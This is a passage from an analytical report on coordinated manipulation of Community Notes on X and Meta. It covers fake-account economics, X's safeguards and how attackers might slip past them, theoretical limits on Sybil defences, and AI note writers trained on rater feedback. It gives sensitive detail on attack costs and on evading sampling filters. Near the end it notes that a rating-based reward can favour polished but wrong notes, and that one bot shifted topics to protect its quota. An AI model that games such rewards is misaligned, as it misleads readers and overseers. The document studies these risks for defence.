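X also uses stabilisation periods to collect more ratings on provisionally Helpful notes. In December 2024 it began stabilising statuses in countries where Community Notes was newer. Since March 2025 it has also given some notes on particular topics more time when the scoring model for that topic does not yet have enough ratings for a confident result.

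### Tags that mark a note as incorrect

Contributors can tag their ratings with reasons, such as "incorrect" for a note they reject. X (2025) describes a model that estimates how likely each rater is to use that tag on a given note, based partly on the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note. If raters who seemed unlikely to use the tag do so more than expected, the note needs a higher score to appear, and if the signal is strong enough, the note is blocked.

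For example, suppose 20 people who usually agree with a note's side have rated it, and the model gives each a 5% chance of tagging it as incorrect. The expected number of such tags is one. Five or more would occur by chance on only about one in 400 such notes, so they would be good evidence that something is wrong with the note.

This is the closest the system comes to checking accuracy. It may partly fix the problem in the religious minority example, where two informed objectors were outvoted by eight people who knew less, because the objectors' tags could now carry more weight than their votes. But the check relies on raters tagging notes sincerely. Accounts with a history of siding with one party could tag that party's accurate notes as incorrect, and the model would treat their objections as unexpected.

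A second rule, from February 2025, gives a note Not Helpful status if it meets all of these conditions:

- at least three people on each side have rated it
- its average rating is 0.4 or less on each side
- the average of the two sides is 0.3 or less

X introduced this rule to improve the quality of the proposed notes that contributors see, but it could also help an attacker. If six hostile accounts, three on each side, are the first to rate a new note, they can give it Not Helpful status by themselves. Two honest approvals on each side would stop the rule from applying, so the attack would work mainly on notes that few people notice.

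### Phone checks and earned writing rights

X's entry rules, which require six months of activity, a verified phone and a clean record, are meant to stop attackers before they rate anything. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* reports that contributors also need a rating score of five before they can write notes. This requirement slows down anyone who wants to plant a false note with a new account, but not anyone who only wants to vote notes down.

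X could tighten these rules, but Selvam and colleagues warn that stricter phone or account-age requirements would also exclude legitimate contributors. Puzzles that test whether a rater is human would slow everyone down and barely raise the cost of an attack, since casting ten ratings costs about 50 cents.

### Asking a random sample

Contributors can normally choose which notes to rate, so a coordinated group can all rate the same note. Population-sampled ratings come from contributors X picks at random and asks to rate. An attacker can still send accounts to rate a note, but cannot choose whom X asks.

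X asks for ratings through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". Anyone else can still rate the note, and their ratings count towards its ordinary score. X then calculates a second score from the sampled ratings alone, and holds the note back if all three of these conditions are true:

- The note has at least eight sampled ratings, including two or more from each side.
- Its sampled score is 0.30 or less.
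- Its sampled score is more than 0.15 below its ordinary score.

A note with an ordinary score of 0.45 and a sampled score of 0.28 meets the last two conditions, so X blocks it if the sample is large enough. A note with scores of 0.42 and 0.29 can appear, because the gap is only 0.13. The outcome depends on the gap when the ordinary score is below 0.45 and on the 0.30 limit when it is above 0.45.

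The rule could block synthetic consensus. Suppose 20 contributors at +0.5 like a note and four at −0.5 reject it. With the averages used earlier, its score is about 0.18. Twelve fake accounts at −0.4 could raise it to 0.41, enough to publish it under the basic formula. Suppose also that X had asked ten of the honest raters, six supporters and all four opponents, for their ratings. Those ratings alone give a score of roughly 0.10 to 0.15, depending on how strongly the penalties pull a small sample towards zero. This is well over 0.15 below the note's score of 0.41, so X would hold the note back.

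To get past the filter, the attacker needs fake accounts in the sample. If X samples 1% of eligible accounts for each note, the attacker needs about 100 accounts for each one that X picks. Ten sampled ratings then require about 1,000 accounts instead of 10, which raises the monthly cost from $30 to $3,000 at $3 per account. Selvam and colleagues calculate this hundredfold increase, using 1% as an illustration.

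Even 1,000 accounts would produce ten or more picks only about 54% of the time. An operator who wanted a 90% chance would need about 1,420. But the operator can reuse the accounts, and 1,000 of them would get about ten picks on every note. Using them on 30 notes in a month would cut the cost to about $100 per note, though it would also give correlated rater detection more data.

The filter does not apply to notes with fewer than eight sampled ratings. According to a 2024 version of its guide, X chooses notes for its requests partly by how recent the post is and how many likes and reposts it will probably get. Notes on obscure posts may therefore get too few sampled ratings, and these notes also take the fewest fake accounts to manipulate.

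Small samples can also mislead. Even if 80% of contributors like a note, there is about a one in five chance that no more than five of eight sampled raters will. Requiring a sizeable gap should prevent some of these mistakes, but X will probably still block some good notes by chance. The filter slows notes down very little, because a note can appear without waiting for a sample.

### Most safeguards can only withhold a note

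Like the penalties in the original formula, the defences added later mostly guard against publishing bad notes and do little to protect good notes from hostile votes.

| Safeguard | What it does | Can it bring back a suppressed note? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated rater detection | Drops suspicious ratings or checks scores without them | Yes, if it drops the hostile ratings |
| Helpfulness filter | Drops raters who often disagree with the outcome | Sometimes, while hostile raters are few |
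| Rescoring without the most active raters | Makes a note gather more ratings | No |
| Four helpful ratings from each side | Withholds a note | No |
| Reversal model | Delays a note | No |
| "Incorrect" tags | Raise the required score or block a note | No |
| Population sample filter | Blocks a note | No |
| Two-week lock | Freezes a note's status | No, but it protects notes that are still public |

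Discarding ratings can restore a note as well as hide one. In the earlier example, nine hostile accounts lowered a note's score from 0.48 to 0.39 and hid it. If X detects the nine accounts and discards their ratings, the score returns to 0.48 and the note reappears. But Telegram subscribers who respond to one request, and otherwise rate whatever they come across, are harder to detect than accounts that work together every day, because they leave much less of a pattern.

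Even without any safeguard, a hidden note can also return if enough new supporters rate it, because notes can lose or regain Helpful status as ratings arrive. After two weeks, X locks the status. This prevents a hostile group from removing a note that is still public, but also prevents supporters from restoring one that the group has hidden.

X could also use sampled ratings to restore notes. In the same example, 90% of the 60 honest raters approved of the note, but the nine hostile accounts reduced overall approval to 78%. A random sample would probably contain few or none of the nine, so it would show approval close to 90%. If X published notes on that evidence, hiding one would require many more accounts. Selvam and colleagues describe the filter only as a way to block notes. Using it to publish notes would be riskier, because a sample that happened to favour a bad note could get it published,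 so X might need to require more than eight ratings.

Each rule that can only withhold notes can also stop good ones, and these losses add up. If four independent checks each stopped 5% of good notes, together they would stop about 19%. The real checks overlap, so the total would be lower, but each one can still stop good notes that the others would let through.

### Open code and data

X publishes its code and data so that anyone can audit the system, but attackers can use them too. Selvam and colleagues trained a small model on the published data to predict a note's helpfulness and viewpoint scores from its text alone, then used the predictions to decide how their invented accounts should rate. Preparing the text of every note for the model cost at most $20.

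The 48-hour delay in the data limits this advantage. X's terms also prohibit using the data for manipulation and bar outsiders from training models on the text of notes. Because attackers have already decided to break the rules, these terms will deter them less than they deter researchers.

Keeping the rules secret would probably not help much, because an account only needs to imitate a viewpoint roughly. Someone who reads the news can tell which notes will please conservatives and vote accordingly, without a model. Publishing the rules weakens some defences more than others. An operator who can run the code can test whether a set of accounts would look suspicious before using them. Random sampling is less affected, since an operator who knows the thresholds still cannot predict whom X will ask.

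Openness has substantial benefits. Indicator's report on the five accounts in the British election and the ISD researchers' hour-by-hour analysis of the hurricane note both depended on X's public data, as did the synthetic consensus study, which led X to add the sampling filter.

There is much less public evidence that the safeguards work. Selvam and colleagues offer a cost calculation for the sampling filter but do not report how many bad notes it has stopped or how many good ones it has blocked. X's guide gives the limits on the reversal model's delays but not how many reversals the delays have prevented. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tested the helpfulness filter more directly, in simulations, and found that switching it off hardly changed the results.

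Outsiders could fill part of this gap by running the published code with one safeguard switched off and checking which extra notes would appear. That would measure how much the safeguard reduces coverage. Measuring how many attacks it stops is harder, because that requires knowing which ratings were hostile.

### What Meta and TikTok disclose

Meta has told the public less about its defences. It told the Oversight Board that it looks for patterns of gaming in contributors' behaviour and had detected no coordinated manipulation of its notes. It also admits new contributors gradually and at random from a waiting list, which makes it harder to enrol a group in time for a particular controversy. Unlike X's sampling, the waiting list applies chance only at admission, and an admitted account can then rate any note.

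Meta's finding of no manipulation is weak evidence that there has been none, because accounts that imitate opponents are designed to look normal and outsiders cannot check the finding without the ratings. Meta told the Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's, including ratings and each note's status history. In September 2026, Meta still said only that it was working out how best to share information.

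Meta's system also lets the author of a post request an additional review of a published note, in which different contributors rate it. If they agree that the note is not helpful, Meta takes it down. Meta describes no equivalent review for the writer of a note that hostile votes have hidden.

Selvam and colleagues know of no publicly disclosed bridging algorithms for fact-checking other than X's and Meta's, so outsiders cannot test TikTok's Footnotes the way they can test X's system.

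Publishing ratings can also put contributors at risk. The Oversight Board warns that a repressive government might identify people from patterns in their behaviour, even if their names are hidden. In such a country, data that helps auditors catch manipulation could also help the authorities find critics.

### Choosing where to launch

A company can also reduce manipulation by not offering notes where organised groups are most likely to attack them. Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when expanding notes beyond the United States. In its 2026 opinion, the Board advised Meta to leave out countries where large disinformation networks have been based, and to add them only after tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the system by testers), show that its safeguards are adequate.

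The Board suggested that Meta identify these countries partly from its own reports on fake account networks, and consider whether the networks' operators have the intent and skill to manipulate information on a large scale. It also advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, where armed groups or governments might use the notes to make propaganda look credible.

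The Board was particularly concerned about the two weeks after publication, when hostile votes can still remove a note. It relied partly on the simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters could suppress targeted notes. Those simulations justify caution but do not measure the risk on Facebook or Instagram. The Board said its advice was conditional because it had no detailed data on Meta's system.

People in countries that are left out lose a way to challenge false claims, including official ones. The countries with the most organised disinformation may also need corrections most.

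On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Infobae's *Meta activa Notas de la Comunidad, la opción para evitar noticias falsas* (2026) reports that Meta has automatic checks for signs of manipulation and internal teams that look for coordinated groups. The public will not see notes during the tests, and professional fact-checking continues. Meta intends to phase out professional fact-checking in each country after a full launch, but The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* reports that Meta has given no timeline.

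The Oversight Board (2026) responded the next day that its risk factors "certainly exist" in some of these countries, but did not name the countries. OhMyGeek!'s *Las «Notas de la Comunidad» llegan a Latinoamérica en Instagram y Facebook* (2026) reports that the International Fact-Checking Network, an association of fact-checkers, pointed to documented disinformation networks in Ecuador and El Salvador. It also raised concerns about Venezuela's long instability and about Nicaragua, where it said the government had abolished elections and arbitrarily detained dissidents.

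Meta's test does not show notes to the public, so it is not a launch and does not necessarily mean that Meta has rejected the Board's advice. The Board welcomed the decision to test first, but was still waiting for the report it had requested on how Meta would choose countries. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that Meta has not said how much coordinated rating would make its safety teams step in. Meta reports more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes in the United States, but these figures do not measure how well the system resists manipulation.

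The tests may also reveal little about how well the safeguards work. As long as no notes appear in public, an attacker gains little by promoting or hiding one, so seeing little manipulation during the tests would not prove that the safeguards work. An attacker could also use the test period to enrol accounts and build convincing rating histories. Meta would learn more from red-teaming, because the testers would attack the system whether or not there was anything to gain.

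## Limits on fake accounts and on each rater's influence

Red-teaming can reveal weaknesses in one company's system, but it cannot show whether a better design would avoid them. Computer scientists and economists have proved more generally that some protections for voting systems are impossible and that others always disadvantage honest users in some way.

### Why a website cannot tell people apart by itself

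Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave Sybil accounts their name. Douceur studied networks in which computers can identify one another only through messages, which is also how a website identifies its users. A website has three ways to check whether two accounts belong to different people. It can rely on a trusted authority, test the accounts itself, or let existing accounts vouch for new ones. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority, the other two methods fail except under conditions that no large system meets.

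A test for fake accounts has to require something that one person could not do for two accounts at once, such as solving a computing puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest user can still pass as 50 people. Making the puzzle harder doesn't help, because the weakest honest user would then fail. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or the attacker can solve the puzzle for one account after another without limit.

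Vouching has similar problems. If a new account needs three existing accounts to vouch for it, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can get many accounts accepted if honest users check newcomers at different times. With 900 honest users, the attacker could use a different name with each of 300 groups of three and end up with 300 accepted accounts.

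The trusted authority may be informal. X's phone checks, for example, rely on phone companies to limit how many numbers each person gets. Douceur warned that changes made for unrelated reasons can undermine this kind of protection. Governments can strengthen it. The University of Cambridge reports that vendors stopped selling text-message verifications for Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others. But the same vendors can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms, so a phone number is poor evidence of a separate person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur's theorem requires an authority that gives each participant exactly one identity, but does not show how to do this.

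### The cost to honest newcomers

If new accounts are easy to create, people can misbehave, abandon their reputation and start again. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how this harms a community in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

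Players do better by cooperating when names are permanent, because others can punish a cheat at the next meeting. If new names are free, a cheat can collect the payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. The community can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players cheat them often enough that starting again is no longer worthwhile.

If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, distrusting every newcomer reduces the average gain from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would help little in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake almost every round.

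Community notes programs also restrict new contributors. X makes them earn the right to write notes, and Meta ignores their ratings until they have submitted ten. A doctor who joins to correct one medical claim therefore has little influence when it would be most useful.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but the same fee burdens some people more than others. A fee high enough to deter a well-funded campaign may also keep out volunteers.

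### Averages that resist extreme votes

A system can also limit how much each account affects the result. Suppose nine honest people score a note 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean and the median (the middle score) are both 0.70. The table shows what happens when hostile accounts add scores of 0. Its last column uses a modified median, explained below.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Modified median |
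|---|---|---|---|
| Nine honest scores | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Nine honest scores and three zeros | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Nine honest scores and ten zeros | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| A single hostile score of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The median withstands a minority of hostile votes much better than the mean, but it fails once they are the majority. A few hostile votes can also move it a long way when honest raters disagree. If six honest raters score a note 0.8 and five score it 0.2, two hostile scores of 0 drop the median from 0.8 to 0.2. With yes-or-no votes, taking the median is the same as majority rule.

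The last row shows a problem for any site with more items than honest people can review. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that a single hostile vote decides the median if no honest person has scored the item. They propose a different guarantee: removing any one voter changes no item's score by more than a fixed amount *L*. Ten hostile voters can then move a score by at most 10*L*, however few honest people have voted.

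Their modified median achieves this by choosing the value *z* that makes the following total as small as possible:

*z*²/(2*L*) + the sum of the distances between *z* and each score

The first term pulls the result towards zero, much as the penalties in X's formula do, and it takes many votes to overcome it. The table uses *L* = 0.1. With *L* = 0.02, the nine honest scores would produce a result of only 0.18, because each person could add no more than 0.02. A tighter limit on attackers therefore requires a larger number of honest voters.

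Allouah and colleagues built this median into a fuller method called Mehestan, which also corrects for harsh and generous raters by comparing their scores on items they have both rated. They proved that Mehestan recovers the raters' shared view if they agree apart from such differences in scale and enough of them rate each item. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and *L* set to 0.1, 1,280 raters per item are enough by their formula. Fewer may be enough, but notes on X average only about 70 ratings.

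In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 items, the limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when nobody attacked and helped considerably when somebody did. However, the hostile voters all submitted the same random scores, whereas real attackers would concentrate on the items they cared about.

### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Online shops faced coordinated raters long before Community Notes existed. Many shops recommend products with a nearest-neighbour method, which finds customers whose ratings resemble yours and suggests what they liked. A vendor who wants to promote a crime novel can create accounts that rate famous crime novels as a typical fan would, then give the vendor's book the highest rating. The method then matches real fans with these accounts and recommends the book to them. To make a rival's book less likely to be recommended, the accounts give it the lowest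 rating instead.

Van Roy and Yan, in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, showed that nearest-neighbour methods are highly susceptible to manipulation, and designed alternatives that are relatively robust. They describe an incident in which manipulation caused Amazon to recommend a gay sex manual to people who viewed a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide.

Attacks on notes differ from a vendor's attacks on a shop's recommendations. The vendor's accounts only have to resemble the customers they want to reach, while accounts that promote a bad note have to resemble two groups that usually disagree. A vendor who fools a few customers still gains some sales because a shop makes different recommendations to different people, but a note has one status for everyone, so a handful of ratings may change nothing or may remove the note for millions of readers. Customers also find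 out whether they like what they bought, and their later ratings can expose a bad recommendation.

### Earning influence by predicting ratings

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) describes a defence that uses those later ratings. Their Influence Limiter, first published in 2007, records how much each rater's vote changes the prediction made for a customer. When the customer rates the item, the system raises the rater's credit if the change made the prediction better and lowers it if the change made the prediction worse.

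A rater's credit caps the harm that the rater's next vote could do. Credit starts at *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to guard against and *c* is the total damage the operator will tolerate. Each account can do at most *c*/*n* in net harm (harm minus good), so *n* accounts together can do at most *c* in net harm.

In a simplified example, the system predicts that you will rate a film 0.5 out of 1, and it measures error as the square of the difference between its prediction and your rating. A new rater with a credit of 0.01 likes the film. The limiter lets this rater raise the prediction only to about 0.51, because a larger increase could add more than 0.01 to the error if you rated the film 0. If you then rate it 1, the rater's credit nearly doubles. After eight such successes, the rater has enough credit to move a prediction from 0.5 to 1.

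The operator could start everyone at 0.0001, which would give the same protection against 100 times as many fake accounts, but an honest rater would then need 15 successes rather than eight. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of *n*/*c*, and that no other design can avoid this loss in the worst case. A well-informed newcomer at first looks just like a lucky guesser, so the system has to discard some of the newcomer's good advice to be safe from the guesser. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to discard everyone's advice.

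The guarantee covers net damage across all items, not damage to any one item. On Community Notes, an account could earn credit by rating a hundred notes about cryptocurrency scams sensibly, then use it all on one note about an election. The guarantee also covers only a vote's immediate effect, and Resnick and Sami acknowledge that attackers could mislead later predictions.

### When no later rating settles the question

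In the film example, the system predicts your taste, so your own rating is the right answer. Notes have no comparable final judge. X's helpfulness filter compares raters' judgments with a note's status, but the raters determine that status. An influence limiter with the same benchmark would be easy to exploit. Half of a coordinated group could rate obscure notes, and the other half could then push those notes to the matching status, so the first half would gain influence without predicting anything.

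Ratings from people whom X picks at random would make a better benchmark, because attackers have little control over who is asked. X could also have professional fact-checkers review a random selection of notes. A selection would be enough as long as raters could not predict which notes the fact-checkers would review.

Either approach would be slow. If X checked one note in 20, eight confirmed successes would take about 160 ratings on average, which is more than most contributors ever submit. The guarantee would also depend on the benchmark's accuracy. If the sampled raters shared a false belief, contributors who knew better would lose influence.

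A system may be able to work with weaker feedback. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, even when people can barely tell whether others have done them a favour. However, the protocol helps users decide whom to deal with, which is an easier problem than reaching a public verdict on a disputed claim.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

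Limits on each account's influence do little if one person can have thousands of accounts. Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" pseudonyms. An intermediary would certify one pseudonym per person in each community, without learning which pseudonym belonged to whom.

They explain the cryptography with an envelope. You write your new pseudonym on a letter, seal it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and sign the outside with your real name. The intermediary checks that you have not applied before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which you then take out and use as a certificate. In their model, these certificates allow full cooperation without dues or fees.

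*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) develops the same idea as a defence against AI-run accounts. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, perhaps after checking a document or meeting them. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so the issuer and the sites cannot link a person's activity even if they work together. A notes system could allow one account per credential and stop a banned rater from returning. But the limit applies per issuer, so a site that accepted credentials from five issuers might admit the same person five times.

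These credentials would protect privacy much better than handing over a passport. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) argues that governments should go further and require platforms to reduce anonymity, so that influential users can be held accountable. That makes some sense for an account with millions of followers, but little for someone whose only influence is one vote on a note.

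Any such requirement would exclude some honest people. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document. They also warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and that an issuer could create fraudulent ones for its own use. A government that did both could change who gets to rate notes on its own claims. Cryptography doesn't remove this dependence on the issuer. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) still starts from credentials that trusted authorities issue, as one would expect from Douceur's theorem.

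The best-known private issuer is World, which identifies people by scanning their irises and was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* reports that its partners include Zoom and Tinder, but that several jurisdictions, including Spain, Brazil and Kenya, have banned it or taken regulatory action. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Orb’s Eye* warns that whoever controls the scanners could track people across borders.

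### Rented accounts and real supporters

Even a perfect check establishes only that a person exists at the time of the check, and somebody else may control the account afterwards. The best evidence of this comes from Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all users had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. This came close to the simultaneous test in Douceur's theorem, with human attention as the scarce resource. Hardly anyone could maintain more than one account, and bots failed the puzzles throughout the study period, 2019 to 2022.

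Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that operators took over much of the Idena network by paying people to pass its tests and hand over their accounts' keys. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts and about 48% of rewards. Idena had made it risky to buy an account outright, because the seller could withdraw a locked deposit and destroy the account. Operators avoided that risk through continuing arrangements with the accounts' owners. The finding is more credible because Nikulin founded Idena and so had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

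The rewards that attracted these users were worth $2 to $14 per session. At that rate, ten verified people would cost $20 to $140, comparable to the $30.50 estimated for ten phone-verified accounts on X. World's experience suggests that many people will register for a modest payment. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) reports that at least 400,000 people in São Paulo had their irises scanned in about three months, after offers of about $105 in cryptocurrency. They did not agree to let anyone else use their accounts, but Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* (2023) described reports of fraudsters buying iris scans to register on the platform.

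Credentials would be a stronger barrier to large operations, particularly if combined with random sampling. An attacker who needed 1,000 accounts would have to recruit 1,000 people, any of whom might talk to a journalist.

Real supporters who coordinate their votes pass every identity check, because each has only one account. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that a system cannot reliably distinguish people who vote as instructed from people who happen to agree. They suggest giving less weight to agreement among people with the same interests and biases, as the bridging algorithm already does for one axis of disagreement. Even so, nine real partisans with valid credentials could hide a good note, as the nine hostile accounts did in the earlier example.

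## AI note writers that learn from ratings

Identity checks and limits on influence protect the verdict on an existing note, but on X, ratings now also affect which notes AI systems write. Since September 2025, AI note writers have drafted notes for contributors to rate, and those ratings determine how many notes each AI writer may submit and which posts it can access. X also trains its own AI writer on past ratings. Someone who manipulates ratings of existing notes may therefore also influence future notes.

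### How ratings set an AI writer's limits

AI writers connect to Community Notes through the AI Note Writer API, an interface that lets outside software fetch posts, submit and delete notes, and read their ratings. Before contributors see a new AI writer's notes, the latest 50 must pass three automatic checks, none of which establishes whether a note is true. Miller and colleagues report that at least 95% of the notes must have working links, and that a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment or abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a model that X trained on past ratings and note statuses. It predicts whether contributors will find a note helpful because the note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.

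Once a writer has passed, its daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes counted

An AI writer's daily limit depends on the hit rate of its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Among human writers' notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to roughly the minimum of five notes a day.

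The hit rate also determines which of four feeds a writer can use:

| Feed | Posts per day | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | None beyond the entry checks |
| Large | 2,308 | 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% Not Helpful |
| XL | 6,489 | Same as Large |
| XXL | 24,389 | Same as Large, plus at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in 90 days |

Posts reach the Small feed after several users have asked for a note. A post can enter the XXL feed after a single weaker signal, such as a user asking Grok (X's chatbot) whether the post is true. The median post in the XXL feed is therefore much newer, at about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the Small feed.

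### Inside the Community Writer

X's own Community Writer is the largest user of the API. Miller and colleagues describe how it worked in June 2026, when X froze its design for four weeks to measure it.

The AI note writer first chooses posts using a small neural network, the Notable Post Model, which estimates whether a post will receive a Helpful note from anyone. The model considers the post's text and engagement, the author's following, and what happened to earlier notes on that author's posts. It lets through only 17% of posts in the XXL feed. That feed contains 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note became Helpful, and the screening reduces that share to 55.8%. The model does not screen the Small feed.

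Two versions of Grok then research each post and write up to three drafts each, unless they conclude that the post needs no note. One is a general model with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, was trained further on what contributors found helpful in the past. ClaimOpinion picks each version's best draft.

Several "rejectors" then filter the drafts:

- The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained version of Grok, predicts whether contributors will rate the note Helpful.
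- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and its 100 latest failures, meaning notes that contributors rated Not Helpful or that the writer deleted after poor ratings.
- The Screenshot Rejector checks whether the cited pages support what the note says about an image or video.

The Community Writer produced roughly 240,000 drafts in June and submitted about 40,000 of them. About 3,600 became Helpful.

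After submission, a Deletion Model checks each note's ratings every 60 seconds. It can delete a note after three ratings if it predicts with very high confidence that the note will fail, and it applies its ordinary threshold from five ratings on. Its inputs are the number of ratings of each kind and the reasons raters gave, grouped by whether the raters' viewpoint scores are positive, neutral or negative. Contributors can no longer see a deleted note, but it still counts in the writer's hit rate.

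The Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes that month and 52% of Helpful ones, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Early deletion contributes to this efficiency by removing weak notes before many people have spent time on them. It also gives the first few raters much more power than later ones.

### Who runs the AI accounts

Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* that, by November 2025, an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle was the most prolific contributor since the start of September, with 1,143 notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all publicly visible notes. Indicator described the people behind such accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

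That description turned out to be largely wrong. The Community Writer's design and code, which X published in the autumn, showed that X itself ran most of the operation. In *Briefing* (2026), DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis found that six accounts powered by the Community Writer had produced more than 90% of AI-written notes in September and 55% of all Helpful notes. DiResta and Mantzarlis argue that X has reclaimed much of the power it had said it was giving to users.

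X says contributors "remain the core and ultimate authority" because a note still needs their ratings to appear. Their ratings do control publication, but raters can only choose among the proposed notes, and X now proposes a large share of them. Human writers often fill gaps. Among posts that had a Helpful note in June, 30% had no AI proposal. Another 42% had no human proposal, so the public would probably have seen no note on those posts without the AI writers.

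Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses the same public API as everyone else and faces the same quotas. X still has a considerable advantage. DiResta and Mantzarlis point out that outsiders must pay for Grok and for access to posts on X, which X's engineers can use for free. X also bars outsiders from training large general-purpose models on its content, so they could not legally build their own CN Grok.

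### How AI notes perform

The most favourable figures come from *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. It covers 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 18.0% became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. AI notes received 304 ratings for each one that became Helpful, and human notes received 908.

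Part of this gap comes from what the two groups write about. AI writers can submit notes only on posts they call misleading, whereas 17.6% of human notes argue that a post is not misleading. X does not intend to show those notes, and excluding them would raise the human rate to about 10.8%. AI writers also work from a feed of posts that users have already questioned. Deleted notes affect the comparison too. When DiResta and Mantzarlis count them, the Helpful rate of X's AI accounts is about 9%, lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers.

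*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between human and AI notes on the same posts. It compares 1,614 notes that the researchers' own AI writer published over three months with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. In the raw figures, 18.0% of the human notes became Helpful, against 13.1% of the AI notes. But the AI notes usually arrived later, because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, and they collected a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes.

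When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This advantage was real but modest, and it came mostly from neutral and left-leaning contributors, who rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Right-leaning contributors rated them only about 0.01 higher.

Both studies found that raters were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary. Purnell gives the example of a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Independent developers have had the same trouble. *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, describes a bot that uses one model to research a post and another to write the note, then checks that the cited page supports the note. Purnell reports that the bot's first version still proposed too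 many poor notes, and that a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric improved it.

DiResta's AI note writer for the American midterm elections had to wait for journalists to repeat what officials had already published, because election offices often block automated visitors. Accurate notes also failed to win agreement. Contributors proposed more than a hundred notes on prominent posts that spread a false rumour about the Texas politician James Talarico, and only about 2% had reached Helpful status when DiResta checked. The bot's own note received five ratings.

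DiResta then had the bot write about health as well, because it needed more successful notes to protect its quota. Ratings had thus changed what the bot wrote about without anyone attacking it. Notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well, while notes on vaccines met hostility.

### Training on community feedback

Before the first AI writer joined Community Notes, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. It also proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback", which would train an AI writer on the ratings of people who disagree with each other. Three of the paper's authors worked on Community Notes.

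In this method, a second model predicts how different kinds of contributors would rate a draft. The system combines these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, i_n, which is the reward for training the writer. Drafts that people on both sides would probably like get a high reward, so the writer becomes more likely to produce similar ones. A related method, Supernotes, uses AI to combine several proposed notes into one that should appeal more widely. Its developers tested it on recruited participants, not on live posts.

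Like the bridging algorithm, the reward doesn't measure truth. Suppose equal numbers of raters on each side would give an accurate draft an average rating of 0.7 and a polished but wrong one 0.8. With the penalties and overall average from the worked example of the bridging algorithm, and leniency set to zero, the accurate draft earns a reward of 0.46 and the wrong one 0.55, so training would favour the wrong draft.

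Li and colleagues name this as one of four risks, and warn that it could grow as AI gets better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. The other three risks are that human writers will lose motivation, that notes will converge on a bland style, and that AI will produce more notes than people can rate.

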